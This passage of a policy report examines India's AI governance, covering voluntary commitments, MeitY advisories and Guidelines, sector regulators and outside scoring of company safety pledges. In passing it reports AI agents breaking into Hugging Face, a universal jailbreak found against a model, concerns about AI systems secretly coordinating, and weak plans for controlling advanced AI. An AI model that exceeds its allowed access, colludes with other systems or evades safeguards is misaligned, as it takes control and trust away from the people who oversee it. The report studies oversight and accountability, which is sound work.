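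During the election, the platforms acted on 909 cases that the Commission had reported to them, according to the Election Commission of India's *Voluntary Code of Ethics by Social Media Platforms* (2019). This press note doesn't give the total number of reports or how many the companies handled within three hours, so the figure doesn't show how well they complied. The Commission was satisfied enough to announce that the code would apply to all future elections. The code was still in use in August 2024, according to the Commission's training slides, *Social Media & Fakes News* (2024).

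Under the model, companies should comply well with the three-hour promise, because removing a post takes little effort. Three hours after reporting a post, the Commission could check whether it was still up, so p was close to 1. A company that broke the promise also risked bringing in the strict rules that the industry had just avoided.

Like the election code, AI pledges are drafted in a hurry, use soft verbs and reflect companies' wish to avoid regulation. They are harder to check, because anyone can see whether a post is still online, while an official outside a company can't see whether it ran its biological weapons tests properly. The code also helped to enforce an existing law, whereas no Indian law requires a developer to test a frontier model before release. An AI commitment would work more like the code if an Indian agency could send a company examples of dangerous answers from its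 chatbot and check three days later whether the chatbot still gave them.

### The online gaming bodies that never started

India planned to co-regulate online gaming. In April 2023 MeitY amended its rules for internet companies so that industry bodies designated by the ministry would decide which real-money games companies could offer. Gaming companies had a strong reason to take part, because approval would have given their games a clear legal status. In the model, b was large and only approved games would get it.

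But the companies' new duties would not begin until three months after the ministry had designated at least three such bodies, and it never designated any. In August 2025, less than two and a half years after the amendment, Parliament passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act. The Act bans all real-money games, including games of skill, and anyone who offers them faces up to three years in prison.

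The system never started, so the episode provides little evidence about whether gaming companies would have complied. It does show that failed self-regulation can hurt a whole industry, since a careful company that had prepared for approval lost its real-money business along with the worst operators.

The precedent also makes the threat of regulation in India more credible, because the ministry that planned the gaming bodies now leads AI policy. AI companies can still reasonably doubt that the government would ban general-purpose chatbots, since it is spending money to help Indian firms build AI models. They have more reason to believe a threat to ban one narrow use, such as apps that make sexual deepfakes.

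## How does Indian policy use voluntary commitments?

India's government tried a mandatory requirement for AI before it turned to voluntary measures. On 1 March 2024 MeitY sent online platforms an advisory, a formal notice telling them to get its "explicit permission" before offering the public "under-tested and unreliable" AI models. It dropped the requirement two weeks later, and in November 2025 it came out against a separate AI law. Eleven months later, the minister in charge announced that it was time to regulate.

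### The permission rule that lasted two weeks

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, calls the first advisory "startling", and its requirements were extensive. Besides getting permission, platforms had to guard against bias, label unreliable models, warn users in a pop-up that answers might be wrong, and report to the ministry on what they had done.

It was unclear which models the rule covered. Every language model sometimes gives wrong answers, so a cautious start-up with a chatbot for farmers would have had to assume that it needed permission. Start-ups complained that the advisory could hold back AI development in India, according to Mondaq's *AI in the spotlight*. The law firm JSA's briefing, *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), attributes the revision to ambiguities in the original.

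The new advisory of 15 March dropped the requirements to get permission and to report to the ministry, but still told platforms to comply immediately, according to Inc42's *IT ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout*. MeitY reportedly sent it to only eight large platforms, including WhatsApp, Microsoft and India's ShareChat.

It is debatable whether the revised advisory was voluntary. Mohanty cites it as an example of self-regulation that a ministry introduces under an existing law but no court would enforce. Yet the eight platforms didn't opt in. The advisory's title also refers to their "due diligence" under the Information Technology Act of 2000, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A platform that ignored the advisory might have worried about losing that protection.

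Nachiappan takes the reversal as a sign of nimble policymaking. It could equally be a sign that MeitY wrote the first version too quickly.

### What did officials, companies and campaigners want?

MeitY's next document, a draft report by a sub-committee on AI governance published in January 2025, was much gentler. It recommended voluntary commitments, a database of AI incidents and a technical secretariat to support self-regulation. The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. Mohanty interviewed his experts at about this time and granted them all anonymity.

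The officials he spoke to wanted companies to obey existing laws and prove it when asked, adapt global AI principles to India, and help with national goals such as support for Indian languages and wider access to computing power. Only part of this is voluntary in the ordinary sense, since companies have to obey the law whether or not they promise to.

Industry mostly wanted two levels of governance, with voluntary measures as the norm and special rules for high-risk uses. Companies also wanted credit for their existing practices and thought any new framework should add something to them. Some executives would take part only if the framework was purely voluntary.

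Mohanty's experts disagreed about where to try self-regulation first. Some would limit it to low-risk uses, where mistakes do less damage while companies work out good practice. Others would extend it to high-risk uses, where companies have more reputation to lose and regulators could learn whether they need binding rules. The second argument depends on how much companies disclose. If a hospital's diagnostic tool misses tumours and its developer doesn't report it, patients are harmed and the regulator learns nothing. Mohanty found that opinion leaned towards starting with low-risk uses and expanding gradually.

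Campaigners argued that self-regulation serves the companies and won't change harmful behaviour, because nobody holds the companies to account. They pointed to the handling of personal data, bias against marginalised groups, and companies' silence about how they find and fix such problems in particular countries. Many of them still thought self-regulation could be useful alongside binding rules.

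Mohanty's account of this group is less direct than the rest. His notes describe interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and consultants, but none with anyone from a campaign group. He takes most of the sceptical arguments from published texts, such as a submission by the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights organisation. MeitY's drafting committee for the Guidelines also had nobody from a consumer or digital rights group, though its members included civil servants, a professor and a partner in a law firm.

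### Caste, language and "commitment fatigue"

Officials and companies disagreed most sharply about adapting global principles. Nearly every AI code includes fairness, but a fairness test has to specify which groups it compares. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to rank two CVs that differ only in the surname. An American test might compare names common among Black and white applicants. In India a surname can reveal caste or religion, so a model could pass the American test and still give lower ranks to Dalit applicants, who come from the castes at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy.

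Indian officials told Mohanty that global principles were not enough. They expected companies to deal with bias as it occurs in India, respect its many languages and train models on local data.

Company executives accepted the need but raised practical objections. They said that detecting hate speech in many languages takes deep knowledge of each culture, and that adding a language often means changing plans for a product. They also complained of "commitment fatigue", meaning that there are now so many voluntary frameworks that companies struggle to find staff to meet local requirements in every country. They asked for incentives and Indian test data, and wanted the government to let them show that they followed global codes such as the G7's.

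The last request doesn't answer the officials' complaint. A company can follow a global code on bias faithfully and never test for caste.

The complaint about fatigue is more reasonable for some promises than others. By the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed five joint pledges, but signing a one-page accord takes little staff time. Testing a model for caste bias in ten languages takes far more, and little of that work would help the company in another market such as Brazil. Companies therefore have the best excuse for avoiding the tests that India most needs. A shared set of Indian tests would weaken that excuse, because researchers could build it once for every company to use. MeitY later recommended giving developers access to reliable test data, one of the executives' requests.

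### Why did the Guidelines reject a separate law?

In the November 2025 Guidelines, MeitY says it wants sector regulators, such as those for banking and telecoms, to govern how people use AI. It generally doesn't want to regulate the underlying technology.

The Guidelines then argue that existing law covers many of the harmful uses. Someone who impersonates a person with a deepfake can break both the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. A company that trains a model on personal data without consent comes under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. This second example is weaker because the act, passed in 2023, was not yet in force when the committee wrote the Guidelines.

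Where the law has gaps, MeitY prefers to amend particular acts. For instance, India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, to prevent sex-selective abortion. The committee suggested reviewing that ban because an AI model that reads medical scans could also reveal the sex. It also wanted to update the Information Technology Act, whose broad definition of an "intermediary" includes cyber cafes but doesn't clearly cover a system that writes its own answers.

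Voluntary measures are meant to deal with new risks while the industry is young. They can change faster than a statute, and their use can give regulators evidence for later rules. As the industry matures, regulators may make some of them mandatory.

This is a sensible plan for a technology that changes every few months, but the evidence may be poor. Suppose 100 companies offer AI tutors to children, and 20 of them sign a code and report no serious harm. MeitY would learn little about the other 80, which are probably the less careful ones. The committee's proposed incident database would help, because the public, as well as companies, could report harm. Companies could do so confidentially and without the threat of penalties. The action plan calls for MeitY to prepare the database in the short term and run it in the medium term, but gives no dates for either.

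MeitY also doesn't specify what evidence would lead it to make a measure mandatory. In the Guidelines, this change comes as the industry matures, but a lawyer and an industry executive whom Mohanty interviewed expected binding rules if self-regulation failed. If a voluntary measure works well, MeitY could make it law as a proven baseline or leave it voluntary because nothing has gone wrong, so a company that wants to avoid a law can't tell whether keeping its promises makes one more or less likely.

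The Guidelines recommend some mandatory measures. The committee wants India to "mandate" ways for users to complain, and to "require" human oversight where losing control of an AI system could be dangerous, especially in critical infrastructure. It also warned of AI systems secretly coordinating with one another, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Four incentives and six checks

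The committee suggested four kinds of incentive for companies that adopt voluntary measures:

- access to regulatory sandboxes
- public recognition, such as a government certificate or rating
- technical help, such as toolkits
- venture capital for firms that innovate responsibly

Toolkits look the most useful because they make a promise easier to keep. A certificate would help if somebody tested the product first. Access to a sandbox would go to firms "adopting voluntary safeguards", so a firm might get in by signing a commitment and then not act on it. The ministry doesn't control where private investors put their venture capital.

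Public contracts are missing from the list, although Mohanty had called financial incentives arguably the most important and gave contracts as an example. In October 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that only companies on an approved list would be able to bid for government AI projects, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*. The newspaper doesn't give the criteria for approval, so it is unclear whether safety commitments will count.

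The committee also proposed six ways of holding companies to promises that no court will enforce:

| Mechanism | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | Companies publish red-teaming results, impact assessments or steps to reduce risk | Companies including the bad results |
| Self-certification | Auditors or standards bodies validate a company's results | A standard that is hard enough to fail |
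| Internal policies | Companies write their commitments into their terms of service | Someone noticing when practice differs |
| Committee hearings | Regulators and members of parliament question companies | Politicians who know what to ask |
| Peer monitoring | Competitors and civil society report violations | Violations that outsiders can see |
| Techno-legal measures | Engineers build the rule into the system | A rule precise enough to put into code |

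Companies can start on most of these without waiting for the government. OpenAI already publishes test results in its system cards, for example. But the committee asked for reports on the risk of harm in India, which a company can't produce by testing only in English.

MeitY has introduced DEPA for AI Training, a system for sharing training data and one of the techno-legal measures discussed in the Guidelines. Lexplosion Solutions' *MeitY Introduces Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture (DEPA) For AI Training* (2026) explains how it works. Suppose a start-up wants to train a model on a hospital's X-rays. The hospital removes the patients' identities, encrypts the images and tags them for tracing. The start-up applies for access and states its purpose, and an electronic contract system checks the request against the hospital's rules. Training then takes place in a secure environment,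 so the start-up never holds the raw images.

Under DEPA, the rule that a company may use the data only for an agreed purpose no longer depends on the company's promise to follow it. But DEPA protects the patients whose images train the model and does little for the patients the model later diagnoses. The committee noted that the system has a limited role once training is over, and that privacy technology can make a model perform worse.

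### Which institutions exist?

The committee recommended a small, permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, study gaps in the law and propose amendments. It suggested the government's Principal Scientific Adviser as chair. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee, with specialists in engineering, law and national security, would advise the group.

MeitY has set up both, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). It created the group in April 2026 under a slightly different name, the AI Governance and Economic Group. The AI Safety Institute's status is less clear. The committee called it "recently established", but a year later officials said the government was considering such an institute, according to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*.

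After listing the six mechanisms, the Guidelines say that MeitY "may publish a schedule to ensure compliance" with them, and give a period of nine to twelve months. It is unclear whether this period applies to publishing the schedule or to complying with the mechanisms. Either way, it ended in November 2026, and the press does not seem to have reported a schedule, though MeitY could have put one on its website without attracting attention. The word "may" also left MeitY free not to publish one. By then MeitY was working on a law, which would make a timetable for voluntary compliance less useful.

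### How labels became compulsory

Labelling AI-generated content went from a voluntary practice to a legal duty within months of the Guidelines. Companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would develop ways to label such content, and Google was already putting invisible watermarks into its own. The committee recognised in the Guidelines that these tools are useful but that malicious users can get around them. It proposed a panel of experts to develop standards, and wanted the new governance group to consider whether India needed further legal measures.

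In February 2026, MeitY amended the rules under the Information Technology Act without waiting for the group. Platforms must now label AI-generated content and remove unlawful material within three hours of an order. In its February summary of the Guidelines, MeitY lists the amendment among the country's existing tools for accountability.

This first conversion didn't follow the committee's plan of gathering evidence, reviewing it and then deciding, because the governance group did not exist until two months later. MeitY was probably responding to the harm deepfakes were causing. The committee had called them "a growing menace" that needed immediate action, and fake sexual images were harming women in particular. The ministry could also act quickly because it only had to amend rules under an existing act.

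Earlier voluntary practice may still have made the change easier. Platforms had promised to meet the same three-hour limit in India's 2019 election code, so they could hardly argue that it was impossible to meet. But that promise covered one kind of violation around polling days, while the new duty applies all year and to far more kinds of content. The limit leaves platforms little time to question an order, so they will probably remove some lawful posts to be safe.

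The duty also falls on platforms, not on everyone who makes a deepfake. NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that rules for intermediaries may be a useful stopgap but can't be a permanent solution, and that regulation must reach anyone who uses AI.

### What do the financial and telecoms regulators propose?

A Reserve Bank of India committee published seven principles for AI in finance in August 2025, and MeitY's committee adapted them for every sector. Under one of them, "Innovation over Restraint", responsible innovation should come before caution, all else being equal.

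The Reserve Bank's committee also recommended a "tolerant" stance towards first-time or one-off errors by AI systems. For example, suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects 500 loan applications because of a fault nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If the bank reports and fixes the fault, its supervisor might not penalise the bank.

This could give regulators evidence they often don't get from voluntary schemes, since a bank that expects a fine has a reason to hide its mistakes. But the 500 applicants still need a remedy. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a first error. Otherwise, a bank could replace its model every year and start with a clean record. MeitY's committee noted the idea without fully adopting it and added that the rule of law is paramount.

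The Reserve Bank has also published a framework for self-regulatory bodies in financial technology, under which industry groups can report regularly to the regulator. Mohanty thought it was too early for a similar body for AI, partly because earlier bodies in gaming and streaming had had problems with the government.

Other regulators have gone further. The securities regulator now requires investment advisers to tell clients how far they use AI, and advisers stay responsible for their decisions. On 30 October 2026 the telecoms regulator, TRAI, published draft guidelines for companies that use AI in their networks or services. Khaitan & Co's *Accountability By Design* (2026) summarises them. Each company would need an AI policy approved by its board, a list of all its AI systems and a safety committee under a senior executive. The company would have to assess each system before using it and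 file its AI policy with TRAI within seven working days of it taking effect.

Parts of this resemble the White House accord, which also asks for internal controls and attention from the board. The main difference is that TRAI would receive both the policy and reports of serious AI failures, while the accord's signatories report to their own boards.

TRAI's draft could also affect AI developers that TRAI doesn't regulate. Telecom companies would be accountable even for AI they buy from others, so a company like Airtel would have good reason to ask its supplier for test results and write safety promises into the contract.

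### Is India moving towards a law?

The first sign of a change came in April 2026, the month MeitY created its governance group. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the group was set to argue for a single legal framework covering developers of large language models and chatbots. Five months earlier, the Guidelines had called a similar kind of law unnecessary.

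On 8 October Vaishnaw said that the "time has come for AI regulation" and promised a consultation paper within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. The consultation paper would cover safety, humanity, skills, inclusivity and harm. He was speaking at the launch of a World Bank report that advised developing countries to rely first on voluntary standards and existing laws.

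MeitY's most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, acknowledged that the World Bank's advice matched India's earlier position, but said times had changed and people now described "existential risks" far more explicitly. In 2025 Mohanty had written that a risk such as superintelligence might not need regulation yet, because there was no tangible evidence of harm. But he expected chemical, biological and nuclear threats to need binding rules.

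Vaishnaw made his announcement nine days after the White House accord was signed. Neither Hindustan Times nor Business Standard mentions the accord in its report, so there is little reason to think that it prompted the announcement. On 23 October he repeated that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

The minister wants to keep voluntary action. He said in October that a law alone can't regulate AI and that industry would have to do most of the work. This sounds more like co-regulation than a strict licensing system.

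Some MeitY officials would rather leave strict rules to sector regulators. One told Hindustan Times that "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone", but that a regulator can be stricter in a critical sector such as banking. MeitY's AI consultation paper will ask who should regulate AI, how to decide who is responsible for harm and what safeguards to require, according to the newspaper's *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*.

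Sector rules suit a bank's loan model better than a frontier model, which they suit badly because the same model may answer medical questions, write code and help with a cyberattack, and no single sector regulator would be responsible for it. The government seems to have noticed this problem. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models.

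If those requirements include compulsory tests before launch, as the headline suggests, India will have partly returned to its position of March 2024. The new rule would apply to only a few very capable models, whereas the old one could have applied to almost any chatbot. India would still need to define "most powerful" clearly, or start-ups will have the same complaint as before.

Indian experts disagree about how quickly India should pass an AI law. Nappinai wants a robust law soon that defines specific crimes to deter misuse and sets clear rules on what developers may do. Kazim Rizvi, who runs the policy think tank The Dialogue, told NDTV that India is right to take its time. He thinks sector regulators can respond to the problems they see while start-ups keep room to experiment. His argument is stronger for investment advice, where a regulator has already acted, than for AI agents that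 work across many sectors.

The month Vaishnaw had allowed for the paper ended on 8 November, and the paper had apparently not appeared by late November. Reports differ on how far the work had got. NDTV Profit's sources described a draft law in its final stages, while officials told NDTV that the paper was still being vetted internally and that drafting of the law would begin only after consultations with other ministries and the public. Both reports could be true if the ministry already has a working text, but public comments are less likely to change that text if it is nearly final.

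NDTV Profit also reported that the public might get 60 days to respond, and that the government was considering legislation in Parliament's Budget Session, which usually starts around the end of January. If MeitY published the paper on 15 December, comments would close on 13 February, in the middle of the session. Officials would then have a few weeks to read the responses and finalise a bill. In 2025 MeitY took about ten months to turn its January draft into the final, non-binding Guidelines.

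## What do outside assessments of compliance find?

Indian officials deciding what to put into law can look at how well companies kept their earlier promises. In the most thorough study, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments. The scores are now out of date because the evidence stops at the end of 2024. Most newer assessments grade companies on safety or openness in general and don't check a particular pledge.

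### How do you score a vague promise?

Wang and colleagues took 30 excerpts from the eight commitments and judged whether each company had done what each excerpt describes, making 480 yes-or-no decisions in all. A company got a point only if its own publications showed that it had kept that part of the commitment. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside studies, so each company could control its score through what it published.

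In one sentence of the seventh commitment, on research into the risks that AI poses to society, companies promised to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. The researchers made each of these four promises an indicator worth one point. To earn the point for trust and safety, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Google got all four points, OpenAI three and Anthropic two.

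The researchers deliberately set a low bar. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, nearly a quarter. The whole team then settled those cases by discussion. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. If two people who have studied the text for months can't agree on whether a company kept a commitment, the company's own staff will probably struggle to tell as well.

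### What were the scores?

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, but it signed only in July 2024 and had less than six months to publish anything before the cut-off.

The averages for the eight commitments were further apart:

| Commitment | Average score |
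|---|---|
| Watermarks and other labels of origin | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The top score is misleading because the researchers gave full marks to the half of signatories that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Without those marks, the overall average would be about 50 percent.

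Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so it is bad that this commitment scored lowest. Eleven companies scored zero. The 17 percent figure comes from the paper's summary, but the results section gives 22.9 percent. The figures differ only because Palantir has a zero in the text and full marks in the table of scores.

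All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because they had all joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the more important point, for sharing non-public information with the government. They did so through agreements that let the institute test their models.

The ranking also depends on how much weight each commitment gets. The commitment on public reporting has seven indicators and the one on rewards for outsiders has two, so public reporting counts for more than three times as much. If every commitment counted equally, Microsoft would overtake Google for third place and the average would fall to 49 percent.

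### What can't the scores tell us?

A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. A company might run a strict programme to catch employees who try to steal model weights, and not disclose it because the details would help a thief. The White House asked for public reports under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could have met the other seven without publishing anything and scored badly. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that at least one company had published something on each of the security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

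A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed the company's behavior. Every signatory got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies do anyway to sell them. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. The researchers suspect that the July group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The gap was even wider between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, and the other signatories (74 percent against 41).

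The White House study cannot measure the pledge's effect because it has no scores for the same companies from before July 2023, or for developers that never signed. King and Lenox, by contrast, were able to compare members with non-members in their study of the chemical industry.

Companies' own accounts of their compliance aren't conclusive either. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but didn't say whether they covered flaws in its AI systems.

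### The three recommendations

The researchers want commitments to fit each company, as well as to be worded more precisely. It made little sense to ask firms that mostly don't build models to protect model weights. The White House did better in its 2024 commitments on sexual images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different kinds of platforms.

The study's last recommendation is public verification. For example, six months after signing, each company could publish a report listing what it did for each commitment and what it would have done anyway. This is the most useful of the three recommendations because it would address both of the study's main limits, at least if companies were honest about what they would have done anyway.

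Anthropic already does some of this by keeping a web page that matches its commitments to its actions, which the researchers cite as an example for other developers. Anthropic (2026) last updated the page in July and notes that the voluntary frameworks overlap considerably. This overlap weakens the complaint about "commitment fatigue" that executives made to Mohanty, because a company can use one set of tests and one web page for several pledges, though tests specific to India are still extra work.

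### How do companies do on the newest safety index?

The most prominent current assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them. The experts considered 37 indicators in six areas, such as tests for dangerous abilities, the quality of safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. Some of the evidence comes from benchmark tests of the companies' models, which the White House study didn't use.

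The institute also sent each company a questionnaire. The table also shows whether each company was among the first 16 to sign the Seoul commitments, according to the list in Wang and colleagues.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Returned the questionnaire | Among the first 16 in Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
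| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes | Yes (as Google) |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes | Yes (as Zhipu) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | D | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No | Yes |

The five companies that returned the questionnaire took the top five places. Answering it is one of the 37 indicators and gives the experts more to award credit for, though the companies that answer may also be more careful. Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba by a hundredth of a point, so the questionnaire could easily have decided their order.

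The experts were harshest about plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The institute's summary gives the best grade in this area as C-, but its table shows nothing above D+. The experts also criticised companies for backing away from their promises. Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped theirs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had anything durable to replace it.

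Some of the criticism concerns gaps that a company could fix by adding a few sentences to its framework. The experts could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without executives' agreement. They want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

Anthropic could score 80 percent in one assessment and C+ in the other because the two measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any reasonable step towards a promise, while the institute's experts use their own judgement to grade whether a company's safety work is good enough. A company can do everything it promised and still get a C if it didn't promise much. The index is therefore a better guide to safety than to compliance, and readers who think the experts worry too much about extreme risks will want to look at the grades for each area separately.

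It is also partly out of date, because its evidence was collected before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### Are companies becoming more open?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only how much developers disclose. Its 100 indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), what the model can do, and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in the previous edition to 40.

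Part of that apparent collapse comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter criteria for several indicators and added companies it had never scored before, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. Checking whether a particular company became more secretive requires comparing its answers on the indicators that didn't change.

IBM scored much higher on the index than in the White House study. Aigazine, a news site, reported that IBM scored 95 on the index, far above the average. In the White House study it got 53 percent, with zeros for red-teaming, for the security of model weights and for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. IBM may have improved in the year between the two studies. More likely, it is very open about how it builds its models but had published little on those three subjects. The two assessments share researchers,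 Klyman and Bommasani, so the difference probably comes from the questions rather than the researchers.

On Mistral the indexes agree. It came last in the safety index and, according to Aigazine, scored 18 for transparency.

### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

The 20 Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science, states that at least 12 companies had such frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. This implies that only about five or six companies had one a few weeks before the deadline. Some of the 12 may not be signatories.

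The Future of Life Institute counts the Seoul commitments as one of ten indicators of information sharing, so its grades are not scores for compliance with them. Its remarks on individual companies are more useful. It records that Z.ai has no published framework and tells Mistral to publish a full one. Both companies had signed the commitments, and the deadline for publishing a framework had passed more than a year earlier.

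xAI did publish a framework, but the institute found no procedure that links a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The Seoul text asks companies to hold back a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds, so xAI delivered the document without the part that was supposed to make it work. Counting frameworks would miss this. Signing also says little about a company's general standard of safety, since xAI and Mistral both scored below Alibaba, which was not among the first 16 signatories.

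### What do companies report under the G7 code?

Companies can also report on themselves. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting scheme for the G7's 2023 code of conduct, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Companies answer standard questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. By the end of November 2026 its list had 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026.

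The OECD doesn't review or verify any of the reports, and it warns that taking part does not certify that an organisation follows the code. OECD (2025) analysed the first reports and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test for risks, but this finding is based on what the organisations wrote about themselves.

The answers vary a lot in form. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the first question, on how the company classifies risks, by referring readers elsewhere. Brookings, an American think tank, studied the first round using the reports, surveys and interviews. It found that the flexible format attracted a wide range of organisations and helped them internally, but made their reports hard to compare.

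The OECD presented a second version in June 2026 to attract more kinds of organisation, and it invites them to update their reports every year (OECD, 2026). The new version did attract a wider range, and the 2026 list includes the operator of the Paris metro. But a longer list isn't evidence that frontier developers are doing more, and Meta isn't on it.

### What have the New Delhi signatories published?

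The G7 scheme matters for India because, according to The Asia Group, the New Delhi signatories should report their progress through channels like it. The Asia Group names eleven signatories, the nine listed in the Indian press plus Amazon and Canada's Cohere. Singh puts the total at thirteen, so two remain unnamed.

None of them is late, because the statistics on AI use are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and the language tests have no deadline. The table draws on the OECD's list, accounts of the summit and the earlier announcements by Google and Anthropic. It doesn't cover other material on the companies' own websites, so a company may have published something even where the entry is "not checked".

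| Company | Statistics on AI use | Multilingual evaluation | Latest G7 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Economic Index, since February 2025 (predates the pledge); newer editions not checked | Evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, announced around the summit; results not checked | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Not checked | Not checked | October 2026 |
| Google | Not checked | Tests in 29 Indic languages and a planned Hindi version of AILuminate, both from 2025 (predate the pledge); newer work not checked | Probably October 2026 |
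| Microsoft | Not checked | Not checked | October 2026 |
| Cohere | Not checked | Models for over 70 languages, launched around the summit; evaluations not checked | October 2026 |
| Amazon | Not checked | Not checked | October 2025 (predates the pledge) |
| Meta | Not checked | Not checked | None listed |
| Sarvam | Not checked | Models for 22 Indian languages, launched around the summit; evaluations not checked | None listed |
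| Gnani | Not checked | Speech recognition model, launched around the summit; evaluations not checked | None listed |
| BharatGen | Not checked | Not checked | None listed |
| Soket | Not checked | Not checked | None listed |

Google's entry is uncertain because the OECD's list includes a report from an American organisation whose name is missing. The 2025 list has the same gap, and the OECD names Google among that year's participants.

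A company's G7 report is also weak evidence of progress on the New Delhi pledge, because the questions are about the G7 code and a company can answer them all without publishing any figures on how people use its AI.

The entries for Cohere, Sarvam and Gnani show how easily a product can be mistaken for compliance. A new model that supports 22 languages may be very good for Indian users, but the companies pledged to evaluate how well models work in those languages. To do that, Sarvam would need to test its model in Santali, for example, and find out where it fails. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the pledge as "a clear, albeit nonbinding, requirement". It seems less clear than that, because each company can choose its languages and keep the results to itself.

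The transparency index could help show whether the pledge makes a difference, because it came out two months before the New Delhi summit and so provides a baseline. In that edition, the use and impact of AI were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Unlike Google and OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek are not among the known signatories. If Google and OpenAI disclose much more about use in later editions and the other two do not, the pledge may be partly responsible. If all four improve equally, the cause is probably something else.

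### Do any of these indexes cover Indian developers?

The White House study and the safety index include no Indian company, and the transparency index doesn't seem to either. The researchers chose the largest or most advanced developers, or those that had signed an American pledge. As a result, no established index tracks the public promise made by the four Indian companies that signed in New Delhi.

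An Indian university could fill the gap fairly cheaply. Wang and colleagues published their search tools and the reason for every score, so a team there could copy the method, replace the 30 indicators with a dozen from the New Delhi text, and score all the signatories before the Geneva summit.

The Indian signatories could also start by reporting on themselves. Infosys, a technology firm, is the only Indian organisation on the OECD's list, and it filed in December 2025 and again in 2026. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has also filed twice, so a start-up with 40 employees could probably file a report too.

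## Who can verify a company's claims?

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. This is very precise for a safety claim, but readers can't confirm it from the text alone. Anyone checking it would need the attempts themselves, the rule for what counts as a refusal, and the version of the model that OpenAI tested. Readers also can't tell from published documents whether a company left something out, such as the result of another test.

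Even a government body may not be able to check a company's most important claim. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that red-teaming had confirmed the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that testers had verified. OpenAI may well have fixed the flaw. But the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word for it, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out.

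*External verification* is a check by a body that the company does not control and that sees evidence the company has not published. The White House study doesn't qualify, because its researchers counted only what companies had published.

### What can each level of access show?

| Access | What the checker gets | A claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
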